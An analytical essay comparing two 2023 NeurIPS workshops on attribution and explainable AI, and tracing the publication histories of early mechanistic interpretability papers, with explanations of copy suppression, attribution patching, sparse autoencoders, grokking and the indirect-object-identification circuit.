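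ATTRIB's organisers wanted to connect a model's behaviour to what its developers can control or reason about. NeurIPS's *Workshops* (2023) gives three of their example questions: which sources in a huge image collection matter most for training a good model, whether aligning a language model requires reinforcement learning, and whether researchers can identify "which subnetwork of a LLM implements addition". The last question is effectively about circuits. Zhang and colleagues distinguish attribution to training data, to internal components and to input features. The organisers named the first two but did not mention input features. When the workshop returned a year later, they summarised its subject on the ATTRIB (2024) site as attribution to training data, algorithm, architecture or scale.

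The organisers of XAI in Action, by contrast, thought that researchers had produced so many explanation methods that nobody was sure what each was for. They proposed to examine uses in healthcare, natural science, auditing, fairness, language processing and law, what was holding each one back, and whether lessons from one field would apply to another. The call did not rule out a paper on an attention head, but such a paper would have been hard to connect to an application.

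| | ATTRIB | XAI in Action |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Friday 15 December | Saturday 16 December |
| Subject | Tracing behaviour to data, model components and learning algorithms | Past, present and future applications of explainable AI |
| Organisers | Seven | Ten |
| Papers | At least 31 | At least 47 |
| Contributed talks | Four | Four |

The invited talks at XAI in Action followed the call fairly closely. Su-In Lee spoke on explainable AI for health, Leilani Gilpin spoke on explaining self-driving cars, and Sameer Singh gave a talk titled "Explanations: Let's talk about them!" Two other speakers focused more on whether explanations can be trusted. Ulrike von Luxburg asked about theoretical guarantees, and Julius Adebayo discussed the faithfulness of explanations produced after training, a subject close to that of Adebayo's 2021 talk at the debugging workshop. ATTRIB's programme included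 a panel, *The Future of Attribution in ML*, and contributed talks by Elan Rosenfeld, Rhys Gould, Nicholas Konz and Theodora Worledge.

NeurIPS lists the organisers of *Attributing Model Behavior at Scale (ATTRIB)* as Tolga Bolukbasi, Logan Engstrom, Kelvin Guu, Andrew Ilyas, Sam Park, Ellie Pavlick and Anders Søgaard. Five of the ten organisers of XAI in Action had ties to Bosch Research, part of an industrial company, and the others worked at universities, eBay or Meta. The ten included Himabindu Lakkaraju, an invited speaker at two of the 2021 workshops on explanation.

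### The circuits papers at ATTRIB

The papers can be grouped by whether they explain a model through its internal parts, its training data, or its inputs and the human concepts they contain. Two further groups are papers that mainly test explanation methods and papers that mainly apply them. A paper counts as circuits-style here if it identifies particular parts of a trained network, such as attention heads, neurons or directions in the activations, and studies what they contribute to the computation. This definition is slightly broader than the narrow sense of "mechanistic".

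At least seven of ATTRIB's papers meet this test, a little under a quarter of those on the programme:

- McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, worked out what one attention head in GPT-2 small does.
- Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, presented a faster way to find circuits.
- Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, split a model's activations into features that people can interpret.
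- Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, studied attention heads that move one step along a sequence, such as from "Monday" to "Tuesday".
- Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues followed the development of a circuit for common German phrases during training.
- Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues searched automatically for circuits in vision models.
- Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for the direction in a language model's activations that represents sentiment.

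The other papers varied widely. Konz gave a talk on a paper about tracing the concepts a network has learned back to its training data, a kind of attribution the organizers had requested in their call. The paper's full title is in *Announcement_18*, a notice on Konz's website.

A paper could also appear at more than one workshop. Gould gave one of ATTRIB's four contributed talks, and ML Anthology lists Gould and colleagues' paper under *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research* (SoLaR), another workshop at the same conference. A study of how the chat model Llama 2 handles competing objectives also appeared at both. SoLaR's organisers had described its subject as fairness, accountability, transparency and safety, so they, like the safety workshop's organisers the year before, could treat interpretability as part of a larger subject.

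Gould and colleagues found successor heads in models from three families, ranging from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. The heads relied on a shared set of features that seem to track a number's last digit, and the researchers could change what the heads did by adding and subtracting these features. Much circuits research had studied a single small model, so finding the same component across models was evidence that some findings would carry over to other models.

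### Copy suppression

Researchers had already noticed attention heads that seemed to make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues found some in their circuit for indirect object identification, a task in which the model must choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence. Olsson and colleagues found heads that did the opposite of induction heads, making a repeated pattern less likely to continue. McDougall and colleagues argued that both kinds of head showed the same behaviour, which they called copy suppression.

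The paper's example is the prompt "All's fair in love and". Early layers of GPT-2 small tend to predict "love" again because the word has just appeared. A head in layer 10, L10H7, then attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers its score as the next word, which leaves more probability for the correct word, "war". The head therefore corrects crude copying by earlier layers, and looks harmful only on tasks where copying is right.

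McDougall and colleagues tested this account in several ways. They took a sample of the predictions on which the head had the most effect, and 80% fitted the pattern. They then examined the head's weights, which show what it would do with any token in the vocabulary:

- For 84.70% of tokens, when the head attended to the token, that same token was among the ten whose scores it lowered most.
- For 95.72% of tokens, when the model was predicting the token, the head attended more strongly to an earlier copy of it than to any other token.

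These tests used simplified inputs, and McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that the attention test does not fully match how the head behaves on real text. Their main test therefore used ordinary web text. They built a stripped-down version of the head that could do only two things: attend to the tokens that the model was already predicting most strongly, and lower the scores of those same tokens. They compared the model's predictions using this version with its predictions after they had replaced the head's direct contribution with an average value. Their measure was

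$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{stripped}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{removed}}},$$

where each $\overline{D}$ is the average difference between the altered model's predictions and the original's, measured as KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). A perfect explanation would score 100%, and one no better than removing the head's contribution would score zero.

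The stripped-down head scored 76.9% overall and 88.1% on the 1% of predictions where removing the head mattered most. These figures measure the share of the head's direct effect on the output that copy suppression explains, not how often the head does it. McDougall and colleagues called the result the most comprehensive account so far of a component's complete role in a language model. It covers far more ordinary text than an explanation of one narrow task, but does not settle when the head acts or how strongly. They also found signs of copy suppression in other models, including weaker signs in the Pythia family, but did not work out the mechanism there.

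They also could not say why such heads form. The heads may form to keep the model from being overconfident. Removing L10H7's direct effect turned GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, which fits this idea. But the head might equally have formed to stop naive copying, with better-calibrated confidence as a side effect.

The full paper also connects copy suppression to self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate when researchers disable an earlier part. Self-repair complicates circuit analysis because it can make an important component look unimportant. McDougall and colleagues disabled the three heads that copy the name to the output in a task that requires choosing the right name. Two copy-suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the compensation that followed, because they had nothing left to suppress and stopped lowering the right name's score.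 Other heads compensated by a different mechanism, which the paper only partly explains. The workshop abstract concentrates on the head itself and does not mention self-repair.

### Attribution patching

McDougall and colleagues needed a whole paper to cover one attention head, so an obvious worry was that circuit analysis would take too long on a large model. Syed and colleagues tried to speed up the search for the parts of a model worth studying.

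The usual method is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on a clean prompt, such as an unfinished sentence in which Mary is giving something to John and John's name should come next, and on a corrupted version with the names changed. They then rerun the clean prompt but replace one internal activation with its value from the corrupted run. If the model becomes much less likely to answer "John", that activation was important. For a connection $E$ between two components, Syed and colleagues write the effect as

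$$\left| L(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(E = e_{\text{corr}})) - L(x_{\text{clean}}) \right|,$$

where $L$ is a measure of the model's performance, $x_{\text{clean}}$ is the clean prompt, $e_{\text{corr}}$ is the connection's value in the corrupted run, and "do" means that the researcher sets the value by hand.

Each connection needs its own run of the model, and Conmy and colleagues (2023) count about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their algorithm, ACDC, automates the work by testing connections and discarding those that make little difference. On one task it kept 68 connections, all of which researchers had previously found by hand. But ACDC still needs a great many runs because it relies on activation patching.

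Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate. It measures how steeply $L$ changes as the connection's value starts to move away from $e_{\text{clean}}$, its value in the clean run, and assumes that the slope stays the same all the way to $e_{\text{corr}}$:

$$\left| (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}} \right|.$$

One backward pass, the calculation that computes gradients in training, gives the slopes for every connection. The whole procedure takes two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the number of connections. Syed and colleagues then rank the connections by their estimated effects and keep the highest-ranked ones.

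They compared attribution patching with ACDC on three tasks whose circuits people had already found: choosing the right name, completing the documentation of a Python function, and predicting a later year than one in the prompt. A method did well if it recovered the connections in the circuit people had found without adding many others. Attribution patching did best on two of the three tasks and on average, while one version of ACDC did best on the third.

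This is surprising because the estimates were poor. On the Python task, they correlated only weakly with the effects that activation patching measured ($R^2 = 0.27$), and on average they overestimated those effects about twofold. The method only has to rank connections, so errors in size matter less, but such a weak correlation suggests that many connections are ranked in the wrong order. Syed and colleagues recommend using attribution patching first and then running ACDC on what remains, which worked better on the Python task than attribution patching alone.

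The benchmark uses circuits that people found by hand as the right answer, though these may be incomplete. It also can't test the method on behaviour that nobody has yet explained, where a faster search would be most useful.

The formula is close to the gradient methods of explainable AI, but it scores internal connections instead of words or pixels. A researcher experienced with saliency maps would have recognised the mathematics and probably some of the problems, such as gradients that mislead when the function is nonlinear. ATTRIB was a good place for researchers studying internal connections and those studying input attribution to exchange ideas, but an expert on input attribution might well have gone to XAI in Action instead.

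### Sparse autoencoders

Both papers treated the network's own parts as the units to explain. Cunningham and colleagues questioned whether those are the right units, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things and are therefore hard to describe. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. If this hypothesis is right, researchers should look for those directions.

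A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to find them. Given a list of activations $x$ from the language model, it calculates how strongly each feature in its dictionary is present, then uses those strengths to rebuild the activations. Cunningham and colleagues trained it to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1,$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt version and $c$ is the list of feature strengths. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilding. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, so that the autoencoder has to describe each activation using only a few. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. Training needs no labels, and a single run took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

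The researchers applied the method mainly to Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. To score thousands of features without reading examples of each, they used other language models, following a procedure from OpenAI. They gave GPT-4 passages where a feature was active and had it describe the feature. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict how active the feature would be on other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity, so a description that predicts perfectly scores 1 and a useless one scores about 0.

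The first five features in one dictionary, an arbitrary selection, give an idea of the results:

| GPT-4's description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and references to court cases | 0.19 |

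"Highly interpretable" in the title therefore means more interpretable than the alternatives. On average, the features in early layers scored well above individual dimensions of the activations, random directions, and directions found by two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last one. Scores were also much lower when the test used only randomly chosen passages, though the new features stayed ahead. The scoring may explain some of the weakness, since GPT-4 saw only the text that activated a feature and not the feature's effect on the model's output.

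Cunningham and colleagues checked those effects by hand in a few cases. One feature responded to apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict "s" next, as expected if the model used the feature to write words such as "let's". They also edited features to make the model behave as if a sentence contained a different name, which took fewer edits than using directions from a standard method. The workshop abstract leaves out the experiment with names and relies more on the automated scores, so it is less clearly mechanistic in the narrow sense.

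The dictionaries also lost information. Replacing the activations in one layer of the smaller model with the rebuilt version raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40. This loss is large, and the missing information could be important. Accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly as the researchers changed $\alpha$, so no dictionary was obviously the best. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to divide the activations into features.

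The method nevertheless attracted a lot of interest, and Anthropic published a larger study of it in October 2023, two months before the workshop. All three of these ATTRIB papers later appeared in the proceedings of other meetings.

### The papers at XAI in Action

Several papers at XAI in Action responded directly to the call for applications. IIL (2023), a music technology lab, announced a paper with two case studies in performance, one on writing music by live coding and the other on moving sound around a space. Zytek and colleagues drew lessons from monitoring wind turbines. In both papers, the explanation had to be useful to someone like a musician or an engineer, who may not care which attention head was responsible.

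Others tested explanation methods. Hedström and colleagues returned to the sanity checks for saliency maps, the subject of Yona's paper at the debugging workshop in 2021. Raman and colleagues studied concept bottleneck models, which Doshi-Velez had discussed at ICML in 2021. They asked whether these models predict a concept from the relevant part of the input or from something elsewhere that correlates with it. This matters because a doctor who corrects one of the model's concepts assumes that the concept means what its name suggests.

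These examples fit the workshop's stated subject, but they are too few to show what share of the 47 or more papers each type made up. *XAI in Action* was also open to research on the insides of networks. Its contributed talks included one by Yu, Chu and colleagues, who work on transformers whose layers have a mathematical interpretation by design, and one by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel.

The talk by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel looks like the clearest exception, since they probably presented their paper from that year on mechanistic interpretability in vision models. To test whether larger models had become easier to understand, they showed people images that strongly or weakly activated a unit in a network, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. Across nine models, neither a larger network nor more training data made the units easier to understand.

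This is mechanistic in the broad sense, because it is about individual units inside a network. But Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel measured how well people understood the units rather than tracing how the units produce an output. Zimmermann and Borowski had taken a similar approach in the paper on feature visualisation at ICML's explainable-AI workshop in 2021. The talk therefore fits better with the workshop's papers on evaluation than with the circuits papers at ATTRIB.

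### Why the papers divided as they did

The calls for papers are the simplest explanation. ATTRIB's organisers listed finding a subnetwork as an example of the work they wanted, while XAI in Action's organisers asked about applications. An author who had found a new circuit and read both calls would have found it easy to choose ATTRIB. But the safety workshop in 2022 and SoLaR in 2023 both attracted papers on circuits without mentioning circuits in their calls.

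The organisers' contacts probably mattered too, more visibly at XAI in Action. Lakkaraju, Adebayo and Zimmermann had all taken part in the explainable-AI workshops of 2021, so the new workshop drew partly on an existing community. Lakkaraju also co-wrote one of its papers. None of ATTRIB's organisers co-wrote any of its listed papers, so the circuits cluster did not come from organisers accepting their own work. But at least one organiser, Bolukbasi, was close to the subject, having co-written a paper on how interpretations of the language model BERT can mislead. McDougall and colleagues cite that paper as a reason to test explanations on a wide range of text.

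The seven circuits papers also came from closely connected researchers. Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy each co-authored three of them, and five had at least one of the two as a co-author. McDougall and colleagues did their work in SERI MATS, a mentoring programme for people entering AI safety research, with Nanda and McGrath as mentors. The same programme supported Cunningham. Syed and colleagues began with a prototype from a hackathon at ARENA, a training course that McDougall organised. In a group this small, one mentor could have recommended the same workshop for several papers. The seven papers are therefore weaker evidence of a general preference for ATTRIB than seven papers from unconnected laboratories would be.

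No author had listed papers at both workshops, though Sameer Singh had a paper at ATTRIB and gave an invited talk at XAI in Action. This fits Zhang and colleagues' description of separate communities, but, as with the 2021 workshops, the programmes name only the authors whose papers were accepted. The lists of submissions would show whether XAI in Action rejected circuits papers or never received any, and a short survey of authors might explain their choice of workshop.

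## Publication histories of early mechanistic papers

Mechanistic interpretability may have lacked a dedicated workshop because machine learning referees did not take it seriously. If so, they would probably have kept it out of the main tracks too. The publication histories of 15 works first posted between 2020 and 2023 provide a way to check this.

### The fifteen works

Two of the early works that later circuits researchers built on, *Zoom In* and *Curve Circuits*, appeared in Distill. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which extended the circuits approach from image networks to language models. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, it contains the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability. It appeared on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website where researchers at Anthropic post their own work, as did the induction-heads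 paper of 2022 and Anthropic's sparse autoencoder study of October 2023.

Four works appeared in main conference tracks in 2023. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Nanda, Chan and colleagues, explains how a small network performs modular addition, and *A Toy Model of Universality* extends their result to other mathematical operations. The other two were Wang and colleagues' study of indirect object identification and Conmy and colleagues' automated search for circuits. Papers on copy suppression, attribution patching and sparse autoencoders appeared at the ATTRIB workshop. *A Tale of Two Circuits*, a study of competing subnetworks, appeared at an ICLR 2023 workshop.

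The last two papers come from academic researchers. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger et al.) tests whether parts of a network play the same roles as the variables in a simpler causal model. Meng and colleagues presented ROME, a method for finding where a language model stores a fact and then editing it. Both papers are mechanistic in the narrow technical sense. But Saphra and Wiegreffe also describe a cultural sense, in which a paper counts if its lead authors entered the field through the mechanistic interpretability or AI alignment communities. These two papers probably do not count in the cultural sense, and excluding them changes the date when main tracks first accepted mechanistic work.

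The list is biased towards success because it consists of well-known papers. A circuits paper that referees rejected in 2021 and its authors then abandoned would not appear. The papers are also not independent. Arthur Conmy co-authored four of the 15, and Jacob Steinhardt co-authored both of the ICLR papers, so a few people who knew how to write for conferences could account for much of the success. But the list is also biased against success because it leaves out most work by NLP interpretability researchers, who were publishing in reviewed venues throughout these years.

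The delay in the table is the time from the first public posting to the start of the conference, rounded to the nearest half month. A dash means there is no known entry.

| Work | First posting | Preprint | Workshop | First peer-reviewed publication | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Zoom In* | March 2020, Distill | – | – | Distill only | – |
| *Curve Circuits* | 2021, Distill | – | – | Distill only | – |
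| Transformer circuits framework | 2021, authors' site | – | – | – | – |
| Causal abstraction | 2021 | 2021 | – | NeurIPS 2021 | Not calculated |
| ROME | February 2022 | February 2022 | – | NeurIPS 2022 | 9.5 months |
| Induction heads | 2022, authors' site | 2022 | – | – | – |
| Grokking | August 2022, forum | January 2023 | – | ICLR 2023, talk | 8.5 months |
| Indirect object identification | Autumn 2022 | November 2022 | NeurIPS 2022, machine learning safety | ICLR 2023, poster | 6 months |
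| Group operations | February 2023 | 6 February 2023 | ICLR 2023, physics for machine learning | ICML 2023 | 5.5 months |
| *A Tale of Two Circuits* | 2023 | 2023 | ICLR 2023 | – | – |
| Automated circuit discovery | April 2023 | 28 April 2023 | – | NeurIPS 2023, spotlight | 7.5 months |
| Sparse autoencoders | 2023 | 2023 | NeurIPS 2023, ATTRIB | Later proceedings | Not calculated |
| Copy suppression | 2023 | 2023 | NeurIPS 2023, ATTRIB | Later proceedings | Not calculated |
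| Attribution patching | 2023 | 2023 | NeurIPS 2023, ATTRIB | Later proceedings | Not calculated |
| Anthropic's sparse autoencoder study | October 2023, authors' site | – | – | – | – |

The venues' pages confirm the four main-track publications of 2023. The evidence for the two academic papers is less direct. Wang and colleagues cite the causal abstraction paper as a NeurIPS 2021 publication but cite ROME only as a preprint, although ROME appeared at NeurIPS in the same month as their paper or the month after.

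The two Distill articles are hard to classify, and Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the series that includes them as blog posts. Counting the two articles as peer-reviewed would add two early publications to the record, but neither appeared at a conference.

### Grokking: how a network learned to add

Researchers at OpenAI had noticed that a small network trained on arithmetic sometimes memorises its training examples, performs badly on new ones for a long time, then suddenly gets the new ones right. They called this grokking. Nanda and colleagues wanted to know what changes inside the network during grokking.

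Their task was addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got every training example right, but did well on the remaining pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

The network had learned to add by rotating around a circle:

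1. It converts each input number $a$ into an angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. The whole number $k$ is a frequency: it sets how many times the angle goes round the circle as $a$ runs from 0 to 113.
2. It combines the two inputs' sines and cosines to get those of the summed angle. With $\alpha$ standing for $w_k a$ and $\beta$ for $w_k b$, the identities are the ones familiar from school trigonometry:

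$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

3. For every possible answer $c$, it computes $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ by rotating back by the angle for $c$. This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.
4. It adds up these cosines over several frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

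Step 4 matters because one frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. The network in the main experiment used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. In the earlier example of 100 + 20, with frequency 14 alone, the right answer, 7, scores 1, but 15 scores 0.998. With all five frequencies weighted equally, 7 scores 5 and 15 scores only about 1.4. The actual network weights the frequencies somewhat differently, but the principle is the same.

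Nobody designed this method or hinted at it in training, so the claim that the network used it needed good evidence. Nanda and colleagues offered several kinds. First, the network's weights and activations were periodic, as the method requires. Second, ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, accounted for almost all of the matrix that turns neuron activity into scores for the answers, and the neurons' activity along those directions closely matched the trigonometric sums in step 2. Third, most individual neurons could be approximated by simple products of sines and cosines at a single frequency.

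The fourth kind of evidence was causal. Removing the five key frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, whereas removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. Replacing the network's final scores with the cosines that the theory predicts also reduced its error on new pairs. This is hard to explain unless the theory describes most of what the network does and the rest is largely noise.

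"Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability" used knowledge of how a network did addition to detect that method before it showed up in test results. It measured the network's error with only the key frequencies left in, and again with only those frequencies taken out. Both measures changed smoothly well before the jump in accuracy. The network first memorised the examples, then built the circuit for addition, and finally lost the memorised solution under weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. The jump came in this last phase, when the circuit was already in place, and was mostly due to the loss of the memorised solution.

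### From a forum post to ICLR

The work first appeared in August 2022 as *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for discussing AI safety research. The post describes an independent research project by Neel Nanda and links to a notebook with the code and interactive graphics. Its main claim was that grokking is closely related to phase changes, the sudden improvements that networks make at many tasks during training. Nanda supported this with several toy problems, such as adding five-digit numbers and completing repeated sequences. The later conference paper is narrower and concentrates on addition modulo 113 and on measuring progress towards the solution.

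Forum readers informally reviewed the post. One argued that phase changes were an artefact of AdamW, the training algorithm Nanda had used, and illustrated the point with a model of 101 weights. In January 2023, about five months after the post, the same reader withdrew the argument, having found that it rested on an unstated and mostly false assumption. The exchange was useful, but the work could go forward without anyone answering the objection.

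*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* is listed on OpenReview, the site where ICLR handles its reviews, under "Social Aspects of Machine Learning", a category that covered AI safety, fairness, privacy, interpretability and ethics. The category was an odd fit for a paper about trigonometry in a one-layer network, but the main track, which accepted the paper, had no category devoted to interpretability. The host workshops similarly accepted circuits papers under the heading of safety.

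The category did the paper no visible harm. ICLR placed it in its "notable top 25%", and Nanda and colleagues gave a talk on it in Kigali in May 2023. In a later addition to the forum post, Nanda described peer review as tedious and guessed that it accounted for less than half of the work's benefit to the field, because attention on Twitter did more to make people aware of the result. But Nanda also thought that review made the paper look more legitimate and easier to cite, and that the writing, ideas and experiments all became much better, largely thanks to Lawrence Chan. Some of the more interesting speculation ended up in an appendix.

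Nanda also thinks people overrate the specific algorithm, and later research gives some reason for caution about how far it generalises. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews work in which networks trained under different settings solved the same addition problem by different mechanisms. Multiplication was harder to interpret because the usual analysis found that networks used nearly every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the choice of analysis. A transform suited to multiplication makes the pattern sparse again and shows that the network converts multiplication into addition, as a slide rule does with logarithms. That paper appeared at a mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML 2026, a venue that did not exist when Nanda posted the original result.

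### Indirect object identification: the circuit

The grokking network did only one task, so critics could reasonably wonder whether similar methods would work on a model trained on ordinary text. Wang and colleagues chose GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, and gave it unfinished sentences in which one person hands something to another, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The model scored the right name higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

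A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that occurs twice and choosing the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found that the model does something similar, using three main groups of attention heads:

- **Duplicate token heads** act at the second "John". They look back to the first one and record that the name has occurred before, and where.
- **S-inhibition heads** act at the end of the sentence. They pick up this record and steer the next group away from "John". (The S stands for the subject of the sentence.)
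- **Name mover heads** also act at the end. They look back at the names and copy the one they attend to most, which is now "Mary", into the prediction.

Four other groups complete the 26-head circuit. Induction heads and the heads that supply them provide a second way to detect the repeated name. Induction heads normally help continue a repeated pattern, so this was a new use for them. Negative name movers lower the score of the right name. One of them is L10H7, which McDougall and colleagues later explained as copy suppression. Backup name movers do little until the main name movers stop working.

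Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the answer. They ran the model on a sentence about Mary and John, but replaced the signal passing along one route, for example from one head to the final prediction, with the signal from a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" fell sharply, the route mattered. After finding the name mover heads this way, they looked for the heads that influenced them, and repeated this back towards the input. This technique, which they called path patching, is more selective than activation patching because it separates a head's direct effect on another component from effects that pass through other heads.

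"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested whether name mover heads copy the names they attend to. In a test on isolated names, all three main name movers ranked the name they were given among their top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

### Testing the circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three quantitative tests because a plausible explanation of 26 heads is easy to produce. All three use the difference between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong one. Let $F(M)$ be the average difference for the whole model $M$, and $F(C)$ the average when only the circuit $C$ is working normally. To switch off the other heads, they replaced each head's output with its average over the sentences with three unrelated names. Averaging over the original sentences would have been a mistake, because the result would still have carried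 the information that one name occurred twice.

**Faithfulness** asks whether the circuit can do the task alone. The full model's average difference was 3.56, and the circuit fell short by

$$|F(M) - F(C)| = 0.46,$$

so it recovered 87% of the model's performance. This is the paper's best-known result, but it is a weak test. A much smaller circuit, without any backup or negative name movers, came even closer, with a gap of 0.1.

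**Completeness** asks whether anything important is missing. Suppose a model has two separate circuits for the same job. Either would pass the faithfulness test, but an explanation that mentions only one is incomplete. To detect this, one can disable the same set of heads $K$ in both the circuit and the full model, and compare the results:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|.$$

If the circuit is complete, the gap should be small for every choice of $K$ within it, but there are too many choices to test them all. The gap stayed small when Wang and colleagues disabled heads at random or a whole group at a time. But when they searched for damaging combinations, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. Their full circuit therefore failed the hardest version of the test, where it did no better than the smaller circuit.

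The backup name movers show why such a test is needed. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers at once, performance fell by only 5% because these backup heads took over. They suspected that this came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, but did not test the idea.

Minimality requires that every head in the circuit be needed. Each head changed the score by at least 1% of its original value in some setting, so none was irrelevant, though some contributed very little.

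Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John, the name already repeated, the figure was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not in itself cause the errors. They conceded that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

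### What the reviewers praised and doubted

ICLR publishes its reviews, and those of this paper led to substantial changes. The main concerns in the programme chairs' summary were that the paper said too little about its limitations and that several claims were overstated or poorly supported. The chairs asked for a more critical discussion and changes to the writing throughout.

One referee noticed that the paper had defined the task incorrectly. It originally said that the model should complete the sentence with "Mary", but the experiments measured whether the model preferred "Mary" to "John". This is a weaker requirement, because a model could prefer the right name nearly every time and still quite often produce another word. GPT-2 small gave "Mary" an average probability of only 49%, since many of the sentences could sensibly continue with a word such as "the".

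The same referee questioned the use of averages. If the circuit's score is too high on some sentences and too low on others, the errors cancel and the average looks good. The circuit does much worse on a stricter measure that averages the size of the error on each sentence. An average may be enough to show how the model usually succeeds, but predicting its failures requires explaining individual sentences.

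A researcher who had helped to answer the referees later reviewed the paper on a forum and said that the two critical ICLR reviews had improved their opinion of academic peer review. The researcher praised Wang and colleagues for explaining a real behaviour in a real language model when most circuits research used toy models, for using the explanation to find errors, and for showing how misleading a badly chosen replacement value can be. As Neel Nanda argued about the grokking paper, publication at a leading conference also made the whole subject look more respectable.

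The forum reviewer had stronger doubts than the referees. A stricter method, developed after the paper, suggested that the circuit was missing something important. The reviewer also distrusted percentages such as 87%, and gave a hypothetical example. Suppose a model has an error of 2.1, random guessing has an error of 10, and a partial explanation has an error of 2.6. The explanation has recovered almost 94% of the improvement over guessing. But a model a hundredth of the size might also have an error of 2.6, in which case the explanation would have missed everything that makes the larger model better. This objection applies to most circuits research on real models, and a higher percentage alone does not answer it.

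Another forum reviewer called the paper a favourite interpretability paper of 2022, but found it hard to read and guessed that conforming to peer review had made it worse. The reviewers disagreed about how much peer review had harmed the paper, but they had less reason to dispute that it had made the claims more accurate.

The ICLR and NeurIPS workshop abstracts still describe a circuit of 28 heads and a task that "requires logical reasoning", while the preprint now describes 26 heads and does not mention logical reasoning.

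### How long publication took

The five delays in the table range from 5.5 to 9.5 months, with a median of 7.5. Much of that time is the usual half-year between the main-track submission deadline and the conference. None of the delays suggests that a paper was rejected several times before a conference accepted it.

The time to publication depends on which start and end dates are used. The grokking paper reached the conference 8.5 months after the forum post but less than four months after the preprint. OpenReview lists its publication date as 1 February 2023, five and a half months after the post, so about three months before the presentation in Kigali, readers could already see that it had passed review.

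Work could also change a good deal between preprint and conference. Conmy and colleagues posted their preprint on automated circuit discovery in April 2023 and revised it three times by the end of October, noting at one point that they were preparing a version that fixed a bug. They presented the work at NeurIPS that December as a spotlight, a distinction given to a minority of accepted papers. The first preprint made the idea available more than seven months before the conference, but it contained the bug.

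These delays cover only papers that were accepted. A paper that three conferences rejected would have been published much later or not at all, and a paper that was never submitted has no delay to measure. The median therefore describes only well-known, accepted work, and would be a poor guide for someone submitting a first circuits paper in 2022.

### Were the main tracks closed?

Six of the 15 works appeared in a main track between 2021 and 2023, and each of the three conferences accepted at least one, so the main tracks were not closed to mechanistic work. Two of the six also received special recognition, which suggests that referees were not hostile to the subject.

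Geiger and colleagues published at NeurIPS in 2021 and Meng and colleagues in 2022, both with papers that study causal mechanisms inside networks. Referees were willing to accept such research when it came from academic groups writing in a familiar style. The forum reviewer's description of the grokking and indirect object identification papers as the joint first mechanistic interpretability work at a top conference is therefore false in the narrow technical sense. It is true, or close to it, for the community that grew out of the Circuits thread, which had no main-track paper in the table until May 2023, more than three years after *Zoom In*.

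This makes it less likely that referees kept the circuits community out because of its subject. A simpler explanation may be that its members submitted few papers. The framework and induction-heads papers stayed on their authors' site, and nothing in their histories suggests that a conference rejected them. Once researchers from this community submitted, several had papers accepted within a year. But the table lists only successes, so it cannot be used to calculate an acceptance rate, and the criticisms of Wang and colleagues' paper suggest that some weaker or less cautious submissions would have been rejected.

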